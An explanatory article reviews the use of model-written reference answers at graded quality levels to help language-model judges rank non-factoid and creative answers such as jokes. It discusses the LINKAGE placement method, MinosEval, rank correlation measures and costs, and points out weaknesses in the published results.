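# Model-written reference answers at several quality levels as an aid to ranking creative responses

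## What are graded silver references, and what problem do they address?

Graded silver references are sample answers to one question that a language model has written at several levels of quality, usually from excellent to bad. An evaluator puts them into the prompt of a language model that scores or ranks other answers to the same question. The samples are called "silver" because no human has corrected them, whereas a "gold" reference is one that a human wrote or approved.

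The technique is part of a wider practice of using a language model (the judge) to evaluate answers (the candidates) instead of human raters, who are slow and expensive. It is meant for non-factoid questions, where facts alone don't determine what a good answer is. *MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a homophone joke and contrasts it with a request for the five highest mountains on Earth. A judge can check an answer about the mountains against a list, but there is no list of correct jokes.

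### How a language model judges answers

Judges work in one of three formats. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one candidate and the judge returns a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two candidates and the judge picks the better one; the evaluator then ranks the candidates by how many comparisons each won. In listwise judging, the prompt contains all the candidates and the judge returns them in order. Each prompt requires one model call, so the number of calls needed to rank n candidates varies widely by format.

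| Format | Candidates in one prompt | Calls for n candidates | Calls for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | n | 6 |
| Pairwise, each pair once | 2 | n(n − 1)/2 | 15 |
| Pairwise, each pair in both orders | 2 | n(n − 1) | 30 |
| Listwise | n | 1 | 1 |

Pointwise scores are easy to collect but separate similar answers badly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models score the same answers ten times each, with no reference answer in the prompt. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent score in only 70 to 80% of runs. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, since most answers look good when judged alone. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the answer GPT-4 preferred strictly higher than the alternative in 50.1% of cases, or 92.6% if ties are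 counted as correct.

The problem seems to lie more in the scoring format than in the judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in pointwise and pairwise formats. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but 3.9% when it compared the two directly. On the pairs where the scores tied but the benchmark's labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. GPT-5 could therefore detect differences that its separate scores had missed when it had another answer to compare with.

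Most of the field uses pairwise preference, according to Anand (2026) in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. Anand also measured the format's main defect, which is that a system wins 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer comes first in the prompt. This bias can be much worse in creative writing. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of two creative texts and got contradictory verdicts on 10.6% of pairs from Kimi-K2.6 and on 78.7% from the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. The usual remedy, used in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is to judge each pair in both orders. This doubles the number of judgments, which already grows with the square of the number of candidates.

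Listwise judging compares all the answers in a single call, which takes much less time than comparing them in pairs. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), ranking fifteen items pair by pair took 105 calls and 2,545 seconds, while ranking them as a list took one call and 98 seconds. The two rankings agreed about equally well with the correct one. The items were engineering test cases, so the result is good evidence that listwise judging would save time on jokes, but weak evidence that it would rank them as well. The whole list also has to fit into one prompt, and Fan and colleagues point out that an ordering alone gives a human reader little idea of why one answer beat another.

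### Why a single reference answer is not enough

Long before language models could judge answers, evaluators counted the words that a candidate answer shared with a known good answer, called the reference. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, is based on the share of the candidate's sequences of one to four words that also occur in the reference. ROUGE is a family of similar metrics from text summarisation. One variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

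BLEU and ROUGE-L, which score a response by its word overlap with a reference answer, can rank a ruined joke far above a good one. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes two homophone jokes, which play on words that sound alike but differ in meaning: "Dentists don't like a hard day at the orifice" (for "office") and "Life is a puzzle, look here for the missing peace" (for "piece"). If the dentist joke is the reference, the puzzle joke meets the request just as well but shares only the words "a" and "the" with it. No two-word sequence matches, so the puzzle joke scores 0 on BLEU, and it scores about 0.21 on ROUGE-L. Changing "orifice" to "office" in the dentist joke removes the pun, but eight of the nine words still match the reference, so that version scores 0.86 on BLEU and 0.89 on ROUGE-L.

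In some fields, the solution is to collect more references. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, explain that many tasks need several references because the same information can be worded equally well in many ways, and that humans must write and verify each one. Unlike two good translations of a sentence, two good jokes may share neither content nor wording, so no practical collection of references would cover the possibilities. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey from 2026, describes reference-based metrics as "weak proxies for humor quality and novelty".

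A language model does not count matching words, so a judge with one reference answer in its prompt is less easily misled than BLEU, but a single reference can still mislead it. One good joke does not show which of its features matter (the subject, the length, the kind of pun, or the fact that it is funny) or how much worse a passable joke would be. Chen and colleagues tested how references affect judges on several kinds of long text. When judges checked the final answer of a long piece of reasoning, a reference raised their average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82. The researchers could not run the test for creative writing because no appropriate reference answers existed. Without references, the judges picked the creative text that humans preferred 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

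### From one reference to a graded set

Graded references replace the single model answer with several answers of unequal quality. For the joke request, the dentist pun might be at the top, a pun that needs explaining in the middle, and the sentence about the office, which has no pun, at the bottom. The differences between the levels show what quality means for this question, which a general instruction such as "reward creativity" cannot do.

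Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, note that a rater who looks at one answer in isolation may not know which grade it deserves, because it is hard to define the line between "relevant" and "highly relevant" in a way that suits every question. A prompt can include an example answer for each grade, they add, if such answers are available. They usually aren't, because somebody would have to write four or five answers to every question, several of them deliberately poor. A language model can write them in seconds, which is the practical reason to use silver references instead of gold ones. However, silver references introduce a new source of bias when the model that writes them also judges the candidates or wrote some of the candidates. Judges show self-preference, a tendency to rate their own model's text higher than independent raters would.

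Any fixed answer against which an evaluator compares candidates is an anchor, and a graded set is a row of anchors in a declared order. Evaluators use the row in two ways:

- **Placement.** The prompt contains one candidate and the ordered references, and the judge returns the position where the candidate belongs. Five references create six positions, from above the best to below the worst. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *LINKAGE*, proposed this procedure for non-factoid questions.
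- **Joint ranking.** The prompt contains all the candidates, and the judge puts them in order. Graded references may stand in the same prompt as context, as they do in the method of Fan and colleagues, but the judge ranks only the candidates.

For six candidates, placement takes six calls and joint ranking takes one, plus at least one call in either case to write the references. A joint ranking of six terrible jokes still has a winner. Arabzadeh and Clarke raise the same worry about pairwise comparison, which may compare one bad answer with another without anyone noticing that the system has failed completely. Placement would reveal the failure, since all six jokes would land near the bottom of the row. But placement can produce ties, because two candidates that fall into the same gap get the same rank. With five references and more than six candidates, at least one tie is certain.

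### How to tell whether a ranking is right

Most tests of these methods compare the judge's ranking of the candidates with a human ranking, using a correlation coefficient to measure how closely the two agree. The two common coefficients range from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones, and authors often report them multiplied by 100.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Suppose the true order of four jokes is A, B, C, D and the judge returns B, A, C, D. Four jokes make six pairs. The judge has five of them the right way round and one, A and B, the wrong way round. Tau is the difference between right and wrong pairs, divided by the number of pairs:

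tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Spearman's rho works with places in the list. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and if there are no ties it reduces to a short formula, in which d is the distance between a candidate's true place and its judged place. A and B are each one place off and the others are correct, so the squared distances add up to 2:

rho = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80

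The same mistake therefore yields 0.67 or 0.80, so a tau from one study can't be compared with a rho from another. Both scores also depend on the length of the list. If the judge swaps two neighbours among six candidates, tau is 0.87 and rho is 0.94. With only two candidates, a swap makes both −1. Chen and colleagues use tau-b, a variant of tau that accounts for ties. If a judge ranked A and B as equal in the example above, its tau-b would be 0.91, so a tie lowers the score less than a wrong order does.

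Both coefficients are the same whether a mistake is at the top or the bottom of the list, so the order A, B, D, C also gives 0.67 and 0.80. Rank-biased overlap instead gives more weight to agreement in the first places, and a lower value of its parameter p increases that weight.

Pooling answers to different questions can also make a model's scores look more useful for ranking than they are. Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all questions pooled together, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the higher figure came from agreement about which questions had drawn good or bad answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing between six jokes written for the same prompt.

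By these measures, word overlap does as badly in practice as in the dentist example. Fan and colleagues collected six answers to each question in two Chinese-language sets and compared each metric's ranking with a human ranking. For the non-factoid questions from AlignBench, a general benchmark, rho was 0.26 for BLEU and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. For those from a set of college entrance exam questions, it was 0.11 and 0.05, little better than a random ranking.

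### Two precedents

Exam boards that mark essays by hand have long relied on graded samples. Senior markers choose real student essays that are typical of each score point, and new markers study them before scoring anything. An essay that earned a 4 leaves less room for argument than a written description of a "4". Both the essays and their grades are gold, because students wrote the essays and experienced people agreed on the grades.

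The precedent for using machine-written samples comes from machine translation. In *Regression for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation with Pseudo References*, Albrecht and Hwa (2007) wanted to evaluate translations without paying human translators to write references, so they used the output of four other translation systems, which they called pseudo-references. Some were mediocre, and some were worse than the translations being evaluated. Using translations that humans had already scored, they trained a statistical model to predict a translation's quality from how closely it resembled each pseudo-reference.

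The trained metric reached a Spearman correlation of 0.632 with human assessments when it used the four machine translations as references, compared with 0.597 with one human translation and 0.644 with four. Several imperfect references thus worked better than one good one and nearly as well as four. Their quality still mattered, since the correlation fell to 0.495 when the only reference came from the worst of the four systems, not far above the 0.459 of a version that measured only fluency.

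Albrecht and Hwa explain why a flawed reference can be useful by picturing quality as a line. A perfect reference sits at the end of the line, so a candidate's distance from it fixes the candidate's position exactly. A flawed reference sits somewhere in the middle, so the same measurement leaves two possible positions, one on either side, but the distance from a second known reference determines which is correct. They also conjecture that a range of differently imperfect texts may separate candidates better than a perfect one does, because two poor translations can look equally bad compared with a perfect translation and quite different compared with translations of similar quality.

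The same reasoning supports graded silver references, but their quality grades come from a very different source. Albrecht and Hwa used a model to infer the quality of their pseudo-references from human scores. A silver reference has the grade requested in the prompt used to generate it, and no human has checked whether the text deserves that grade.

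## How can an answer be scored by its place among better and worse ones?

Placement scores a candidate answer by its position among graded references. Yang and colleagues called their method LINKAGE, short for "listwise ranking among varied-quality references". They modelled it on search-engine research, where ranking methods had moved from scoring documents one at a time to comparing pairs and then to ordering whole lists.

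Their two judges were Mistral-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Both are now several generations old, so the results below are better evidence about how placement works than about how much it would help a current judge.

### Placing one candidate

Given m references sorted from best to worst, the judge assigns a candidate answer a number from 1 (better than every reference) to m + 1 (worse than all of them). With four references, a 3 means the candidate belongs below the best two and above the worst two. The evaluator repeats this for each candidate and orders them by number.

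The placement prompt doesn't define quality. When Yang and colleagues had the same judges score answers from 0 to 10, they listed fluency, accuracy, truthfulness, objectivity and redundancy as criteria. In placement, the judge has to work out the standard from the differences between the references. Leaving out fixed criteria would suit a request for a joke, since objectivity doesn't make a joke better. But the experiments therefore changed both the format and the instructions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

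An evaluator could use the same references for pairwise judging instead. The judge would compare candidate c with each reference r separately, and the result f would be 1 if the candidate is better, −1 if the reference is better and 0 for a tie. The candidate's score is the sum of these results, with a weight w for the grade of each reference:

score(c) = w₁ f(c, r₁) + w₂ f(c, r₂) + … + wₘ f(c, rₘ)

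This takes m calls per candidate, whereas placement takes one. With 100 candidates and four references, that means 400 calls instead of 100. However, the placement prompt is longer, and the researchers list the need for a judge that understands long texts among the method's limitations.

### Where the references come from

Some datasets already contain several human-graded answers to each question. For these, Yang and colleagues drew references at random from each grade, using one answer from each of four grades for one dataset and two from each for another. A candidate can take nine positions among eight references, but the references represent only four levels of quality. The order of two references with the same grade is arbitrary, so it means little whether a candidate lands between them or above both.

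For other datasets, which have only one gold answer to each question, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite that answer and had other models write three worse ones. The rewrite ensures that models wrote every reference. Otherwise, the best reference would be the only one in a human style, and the judge might treat that style as a sign of quality.

If there is no gold answer, GPT-4 answers the question, and the other models write the worse answers as before. Anyone ranking jokes written for a new prompt has no gold answer to use.

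The prompt for the worse answers calls for large gaps in quality and defines each level by what it lacks. It also includes three worked examples, one with a question about how to concentrate.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Reasonable and convincing | Full advice on goals, distractions, breaks and health |
| Answer 1 | Answers the question, but not convincingly enough | The same advice cut down to keywords |
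| Answer 2 | Does not answer the question, or answers it unreasonably | Enjoy your work and concentration will follow |
| Answer 3 | Out of context or makes no sense | Students should study and not ask childish questions |

These definitions suit questions that call for an explanation. None of them mentions humour or originality, so someone evaluating jokes would have to write new definitions.

Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B each wrote a set of three worse answers. For each level, the researchers picked at random from the three sets to make the references more diverse. If a single model had written all the worse answers, they would probably have shared its habits of phrasing and structure, and the judge might have treated those habits as signs of low quality.

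### How well placement agreed with human grades

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on two datasets in which people had graded every candidate on a four-level scale. ANTIQUE contains questions and replies from the website Yahoo! Answers. The researchers used 500 of its questions, with about 20 answers each. TREC-DL-NF consists of 55 non-factoid questions from a public competition for search systems, with about 100 web passages each, almost half of which are irrelevant to the question. Both datasets therefore test whether a judge can sort text of mixed quality into four broad grades, which requires less fine distinctions than ranking six competent jokes.

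The table shows Spearman's rho, multiplied by 100, for lists of human-graded references. "Worked examples" means the prompt also included a few solved cases of the judging task.

| Method | Mistral-7B, ANTIQUE | Mistral-7B, TREC-DL-NF | GPT-3.5, ANTIQUE | GPT-3.5, TREC-DL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, no references | 25.0 | 27.7 | 31.2 | 36.4 |
| Pointwise, with the reference list | 25.2 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 42.9 |
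| Pairwise, against each reference | 21.3 | 29.7 | 34.9 | 36.9 |
| Placement | 37.9 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Placement, with worked examples | 42.0 | 47.3 | 35.4 | 43.3 |

The most useful comparison is between placement and pointwise scoring with the reference list, because the judge sees the same references in both. For Mistral-7B on ANTIQUE, adding the list to a pointwise prompt made almost no difference, but asking for a position in the list raised the correlation from 25.2 to 37.9. For GPT-3.5 on TREC-DL-NF, however, adding the list raised the correlation from 36.4 to 42.9, and asking for a position then added only 0.3.

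Placement beat every other method by a large margin with Mistral-7B as the judge, but not with GPT-3.5, although Yang and colleagues write that it did with both. On ANTIQUE, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with pairwise comparison than with placement unless the placement prompt included worked examples, and the main results give worked examples only for placement.

Mistral-7B also had more room to improve. On ANTIQUE, its pointwise and pairwise judgments agreed with the human grades less well than ROUGE-1, which only counts shared words and scored 25.6 for agreement. Placement may therefore help most when a judge does badly without it. This would fit the later finding by Fan and colleagues that a GPT-4-class judge usually did better with plain listwise ranking.

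All these figures depend on which references the researchers drew, so they repeated the ANTIQUE experiment with two more random draws. Mistral-7B's correlation for placement with worked examples stayed between 40.8 and 42.0, far above its average of 21.3 for pairwise comparison. GPT-3.5's ranged from 31.4 to 35.4, and the main results include the highest of the three. Averaged over the three draws, GPT-3.5 reached 33.4 with placement and 34.3 with pairwise comparison, so placement's small advantage disappears.

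### Silver lists against human-graded lists

To test silver references, Yang and colleagues hid human-graded answers from the judge. In one condition they hid all but a single top-graded answer, which served as the gold answer, and in another they hid them all. The questions came from the same two datasets, so the results can be compared with those for human-graded lists.

| Judge and dataset | Human-graded list | Silver list from one gold answer | Silver list with no gold answer |
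|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ANTIQUE, worked examples | 42.0 | 47.1 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ANTIQUE, no worked examples | 37.9 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B, TREC-DL-NF, worked examples | 47.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TREC-DL-NF, no worked examples | 35.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| GPT-3.5, ANTIQUE, worked examples | 35.4 | 33.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3.5, TREC-DL-NF, worked examples | 43.3 | 48.5 | 47.0 |

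The silver lists did better than the human-graded list in seven of the twelve comparisons. That is too even a split to call them superior, but it is a good result for references that no human checked. When no gold answer was available, placing candidates in a silver list with worked examples raised the correlation by 9 to 19 points over scoring them without references, depending on the judge and the dataset.

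Why would unchecked references work as well as answers that people had graded? The experiments don't settle this, but several explanations are plausible.

The human grades are unreliable. For *ANTIQUE*, Hashemi, Aliannejadi and colleagues paid three crowd workers to grade each answer. In about 13% of cases all three chose different grades, and the answer went to a second round. An expert settled the remaining 776 cases. The researchers also rejected 12% of all judgments for failing quality checks, and they accepted the answer that the original asker had marked as best without having anyone grade it. A list built from these grades will sometimes be in the wrong order, although the judge's prompt describes it as sorted.

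Style may matter too. Answers from a public website differ in length, spelling and tone as well as in quality, and a judge has to guess which differences count. A silver list is more uniform, and the prompt that produces it specifies wide gaps between the levels. Nobody has separated this effect from that of unreliable grades. One way would be to repeat the test after a model has rewritten the human-graded answers in a single style, with their grades unchanged.

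The silver lists also had an advantage on ANTIQUE that they would not have elsewhere. The definitions of the three worse levels match, almost word for word, the ones that Hashemi and colleagues gave their crowd workers, so the models wrote to the same standard that was later used to check the judge. At least one of the worked examples in the generation prompt, a question about the charge of iron in a chemical compound, also comes from ANTIQUE. Fan and colleagues list a reference answer to it that is nearly identical to the prompt's Answer 1, which is one level below gold. The prompt's gold answer explains the chemistry more fully, so at least in this case, the silver scale extends above what the dataset treats as a good answer.

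Finally, GPT-4 was a much stronger model than either judge. Three-quarters of ANTIQUE's questions begin with "how" or "why", and a GPT-4 answer at the top of the list can give a small judge an explanation it lacks. If this was the main benefit, the lists would help less when the judge has as much knowledge as the writer, and they would help little with jokes, which rarely depend on knowledge that the judge lacks.

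### Length and mix of the list

Yang and colleagues also varied the composition of the human-graded lists, using Mistral-7B as the judge. In the table, each digit is the grade of one reference, so 33321000 is a list with three excellent answers, one good, one poor and three that make no sense. The figures are again Spearman's rho times 100.

| Grades in the list | ANTIQUE, no worked examples | ANTIQUE, three worked examples | TREC-DL-NF, no worked examples | TREC-DL-NF, three worked examples |
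|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3210 | 26.0 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 34.8 |
| 33321000 | 32.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 |
| 33221100 | 22.9 | 27.2 | 27.6 | 36.3 |
| 32221110 | 29.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 | 34.4 |

The list of eight with two answers at each grade (33221100) came first on TREC-DL-NF, though by small margins. On ANTIQUE it came last, both with and without worked examples, while the list with many excellent and many terrible answers came first by a wide margin. The ANTIQUE results contradict the researchers' conclusion that it is always best to sample the grades evenly.

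Their conclusion about length has a similar problem. They write that more references help on ANTIQUE, where the data are noisy, and hurt on TREC-DL-NF. If the grades are kept even, the table shows the opposite. Going from four references to eight lowers the correlation from 29.7 to 27.2 on ANTIQUE and raises it from 34.8 to 36.3 on TREC-DL-NF (with worked examples in both cases). Somebody may have swapped the labels of two ANTIQUE rows, because switching them back would make the even list the best one on ANTIQUE and the longer list would help. But this is a guess, and it would not explain the mismatch on TREC-DL-NF.

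The mix of grades also seems to matter less than the choice of candidates. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B scored 42.0 on ANTIQUE with an even list of eight and worked examples, but the same kind of list scored only 27.2 in the comparison of mixes. That comparison used one fixed set of candidates, which was presumably harder to rank. This difference of about 15 points is twice the gap between the best and worst mixes on ANTIQUE.

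### Finding the best answer and ordering the rest

The third dataset was closer to the task of ranking model-written answers. Yang and colleagues took 50 questions from WebGLM, a collection of questions with supporting web pages. GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each question, one of them using web pages that included irrelevant ones, and Mistral-7B wrote a third. A single expert graded all three. The judge model was also Mistral-7B, so one of the three answers it judged for each question was its own.

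| Method | Found the best answer | Found both the best and the worst |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pointwise, with references | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Pairwise, against each reference | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Placement | 0.76 | 0.34 |

Placement found the best answer to 38 of the 50 questions, 11 more than the next-best method. But it identified both the best and the worst answers for only 17 questions, compared with 22 for BLEU. That gap of five could easily be due to chance. Comparing placement with random guessing is more informative. After it found the best answer to those 38 questions, two candidates remained for each, and flipping a coin would have picked the worse one about 19 times, compared with placement's 17.

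Ties are a likely cause, since two decent answers can easily fall into the same gap in a short list. If the researchers counted a tie for first place as finding the best answer, ties would also have inflated the 0.76. On this evidence, placement looks promising for picking the best of several answers, but it would need a way to break ties to produce a complete ranking.

### A mediocre answer in first place

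Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "What is wifi vs bluetooth?" from TREC-DL-NF. The list contains four references:

1. The best explains that Wi-Fi usually connects devices through an access point, while Bluetooth usually connects two devices directly.
2. The next compares their range and the number of devices they can connect.
3. A weaker one calls them different standards and describes only what Bluetooth is good for.
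4. The worst is about how much Bluetooth bandwidth headphones use.

One candidate tells owners of an Apple Watch to turn on both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It mentions both technologies but does not compare them, and its human grade is 0 out of 3. Another candidate explains how to share a phone's internet connection over Bluetooth. It doesn't compare the two technologies either, but its human grade is 2.

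To compare the methods, the researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 10. Pointwise scoring gave the watch answer 5 and the phone answer 6. In pairwise comparison, both answers lost to the first three references and beat the last. With equal weights, each answer's total was −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2 on a scale from −4 to 4, which converts to 2.5. In placement, the watch answer ranked below all four references and scored 0, while the phone answer ranked above all four and scored 10.

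Placement separated two candidates that the other methods could barely tell apart and put them in the right order, which the researchers present as a success. But it placed the phone answer too high. With a grade of 2, that answer belongs near the second reference, yet it landed above a reference with a grade of 3 that actually answers the question. In pairwise comparison, it had lost to that reference and to the two below it.

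Rank correlation can't detect such an error. With these two candidates, rho is 1 whether the phone answer comes first, second or fourth, as long as the watch answer comes lower. The error matters if the evaluator wants to know how good an answer is, not just how it compares with its rivals. Placement can show that every joke in a set is terrible only if the judge reliably puts terrible jokes near the bottom.

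### Using positions to compare whole systems

In *Typed-RAG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) later did rely on the positions themselves to compare three ways of answering non-factoid questions: a model on its own, a model with retrieved documents, and their own system, which first breaks a question into parts. They built silver lists with the prompts from LINKAGE, then had GPT-4o grade each finished reference from 0 to 3 instead of assuming it matched the quality level requested. The grades still come from a model, but they can reveal a reference that was meant to be bad and turned out well.

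To get one score for each system, they averaged the reciprocals of its positions, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and fifth as 1/5. A system whose answers came first, second and fifth would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.57. Mistakes at the top of the list distort the average most, as the error in the Wi-Fi example would. Placing an answer first instead of second raises its value by 0.5, while placing it fourth instead of fifth raises it by only 0.05.

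The scores also depended heavily on the judge. When Mistral-7B both wrote and judged the answers, the model on its own beat the new system on two of the six sets of questions. When GPT-4o mini judged instead, the new system won on all six. Lee and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different judges and recommend comparing how systems rank under a single judge, but here the ranking also changed with the judge. They acknowledge that using a model to evaluate its own answers may have introduced bias.

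The prompt printed by Lee and colleagues contains a numbering error. In it, the judge is told to return 4 for a candidate that is worse than all four references. The correct number is 5, as in the original prompt, because 4 is the position just above the worst reference. A judge that followed the instruction would give the same score to an answer that beats only the worst reference and to one that beats none.

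## How does MinosEval use five silver answers, and how much do they help?

MinosEval (Fan et al., 2025) uses graded references as context for ranking responses together, instead of for placement. On non-factoid questions, adding five silver answers to the judge's prompt raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings by about 5 to 7 points (correlations here and below are multiplied by 100). On factual questions, the silver answers seem to have made the rankings slightly worse.

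### Sorting the questions

MinosEval first uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the questions into factoid and non-factoid, given a short definition and a few solved examples. "Why did the founder of Daewoo get a 10-year jail sentence?" counts as factoid, while "Why is yawning contagious?" does not. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the border is debatable, and a biologist might well classify the yawning question as factoid. GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels on 91 to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset, when it had five examples, and on 82 to 89% when it had none.

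For a factoid question, GPT-4o extracts the key points of the gold reference. If the question is whom the Taj Mahal commemorates, the key point is that it honours Mumtaz Mahal, the wife of Shah Jahan. A much smaller model, trained to recognise whether one text implies another, then compares each candidate with each key point. It estimates the probability e that the candidate implies the point and the probability c that the candidate contradicts it. The candidate's score is the average difference over all k points:

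score = [(e₁ − c₁) + (e₂ − c₂) + … + (eₖ − cₖ)] / k

A candidate that clearly states one of two key points and ignores the other would score about 0.5. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) refined the idea in *Judge Like Human Examiners* by giving each point a weight from 1 to 3 and scoring contradictions separately.

### Writing five answers and ranking the candidates

For a non-factoid question, MinosEval makes two calls. In the first, the model writes five answers, labelled Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor and Bad. The prompt contains the question, the gold reference and four criteria: factual accuracy, logic, conciseness and clarity. Originality is not a criterion. Unlike the LINKAGE prompt, this one doesn't define the levels or include worked examples, so the model has to choose what separates a Fair answer from a Poor one.

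The second prompt contains the question, the gold reference, the five labelled silver answers and all the candidates. The judge ranks the candidates from best to worst and leaves the silver answers out of the ranking.

Both prompts therefore need a gold reference. If none exists, an evaluator would have to run the prompts without one or have a model write a substitute. Fan and colleagues tested neither option.

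Fan and colleagues give an example in which the user complains of being under a lot of pressure and the model has to reply as a cheerful, slightly naughty friend. They print parts of the gold reference and of the silver answers. The gold reference includes a joke about a broken stress meter and a promise to be "always here to listen and cheer you on", which the Excellent answer repeats word for word. The Good answer offers support in fewer words, the Fair one tells the user not to worry too much, the Poor one remarks that the user seems stressed, and the Bad one predicts that things will improve in a few days. If this case is typical, the Excellent answer adds little to the gold reference, and most of the new information comes from the other four.

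In an invented example, a user asks for a one-line joke about a baker, and the gold reference is "The baker quit because she couldn't make enough dough."

| Label in the ranking prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Excellent | The baker resigned because she kneaded a change. |
| Good | Bakers are rich because they have so much dough. |
| Fair | The baker had a lot of dough, which is funny because dough also means money. |
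| Poor | The baker was tired of making bread, so she quit. |
| Bad | Bread contains flour, water and yeast. |
| Candidate A | Why did the baker go to work? To bake bread! |
| Candidate B | The baker told stale jokes, but she was on a roll. |
| Candidate C | The baker loafed around all day. |

A good judge would return B, C, A. Candidate A has the form of a joke but no pun, and the lack of a pun also separates the Poor answer from the three above it. So the silver answers could correct a judge that gives too much credit for the question-and-answer form.

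Candidates B and C are harder to separate. In placement, both might fall between Excellent and Good and tie. In joint ranking, the judge sees them side by side and has to choose, perhaps preferring B for its two puns.

Fan and colleagues also say the silver answers help with interpreting the results, since a reader can compare the candidates with them to see whether the winner is any good. But the reader has to make that comparison alone, because the judge doesn't report where the candidates fall among the silver answers.

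### What the extra calls cost

Automatic sorting brings the total for a non-factoid question to three calls, however many candidates there are, compared with one for plain joint ranking.

Counting calls understates the cost of MinosEval, because writing text costs more than reading it. By the prices listed in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), each token (a word or part of a word) that GPT-5.4 writes costs six times as much as each one it reads.

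MinosEval costs about six times as much as plain joint ranking if all answers are equally long, writing an answer costs six times as much as reading one, and the instructions are not counted. Plain joint ranking takes one call, in which the model reads the gold reference and six candidates, for a cost of 7 units. MinosEval takes two calls. In the first, the model reads the gold reference and writes five silver answers. In the second, it reads all twelve answers. The total cost is 13 + (5 × 6) = 43 units.

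For the same money, an evaluator could run the plain ranking six times, with the candidates in a different order each time, and average the results. Fan and colleagues did not compare this with using silver answers. Silver answers become better value when new candidates for the same question keep arriving, as in a benchmark, because the evaluator can reuse the silver answers.

### Questions, candidates and human rankings

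Fan and colleagues tested MinosEval on four datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Factoid | Non-factoid | Candidates per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE_S5 | Yahoo! Answers (English) | 96 | 404 | 2 to 4 |
| TREC-DL-NF_S5 | Web searches (English) | 28 | 27 | 2 to 4 |
| AlignBench_Minos | Requests to chatbots (Chinese) | 299 | 384 | 6 |
| GaokaoBench_Minos | College entrance exams (Chinese) | 158 | 247 | 6 |

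The English questions are those used in the LINKAGE experiments. "S5" means the researchers drew five samples of candidates for each dataset and averaged the results. Fan and colleagues reclassified 96 of the 500 questions in ANTIQUE and 28 of the 55 in TREC-DL-NF as factoid, although both datasets were supposed to contain only non-factoid questions. One of the reclassified questions is a request to define "visceral". By this standard, about half of the TREC questions that Yang and colleagues used to test placement had factual answers.

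For the Chinese datasets, six models answered each question: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, and four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Qwen2.5, GLM-4, Llama 3.1 and InternLM2). One doctoral student, two master's students and GPT-4o each ranked the six answers independently. Their rankings were then reconciled through discussion into a single ranking without ties. GPT-4o wrote one of the six answers, helped rank them, and was also the judge, which raises a problem of circularity.

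The students changed GPT-4o's ranking in 98.4% of cases. Even swapping two neighbouring answers counts as a change, and six answers have 720 possible orders, so this figure makes GPT-4o look worse than it is. Fan and colleagues do not report how well the students agreed with each other before the discussion, which would be more useful. Without that number, one can't tell how close a rho of 60 is to the best any judge could achieve.

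### The gain on non-factoid questions

Plain joint ranking is the right baseline for measuring what the silver answers add because its prompt, like MinosEval's, contains the gold reference and all the candidates. The printed prompts for pointwise and pairwise judging contain no gold reference, so those methods differ from MinosEval in more than one way. The table shows Spearman's rho for non-factoid questions only.

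| Method | AlignBench_Minos | GaokaoBench_Minos | ANTIQUE_S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 47.0 | 43.6 | 55.0 |
| Pairwise | 55.6 | 64.2 | 68.3 |
| Plain joint ranking | 53.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 |
| Joint ranking with five silver answers | 60.1 | 81.2 | 75.9 |

For the Chinese figures in the last row, people sorted the questions. When GPT-4o sorted them, rho was 58.2 on AlignBench_Minos and 81.1 on GaokaoBench_Minos, because some non-factoid questions went to key-point scoring by mistake.

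The size of the gain is easier to see in Kendall's tau, which rose from 43.4 to 49.9 on AlignBench_Minos. Six candidates form 15 pairs, so these scores mean the judge ordered an average of 11.2 pairs correctly with silver answers and 10.8 without them, or about one more correct pair for every two questions. On GaokaoBench_Minos, the average rose from 12.5 to 12.9 correct pairs.

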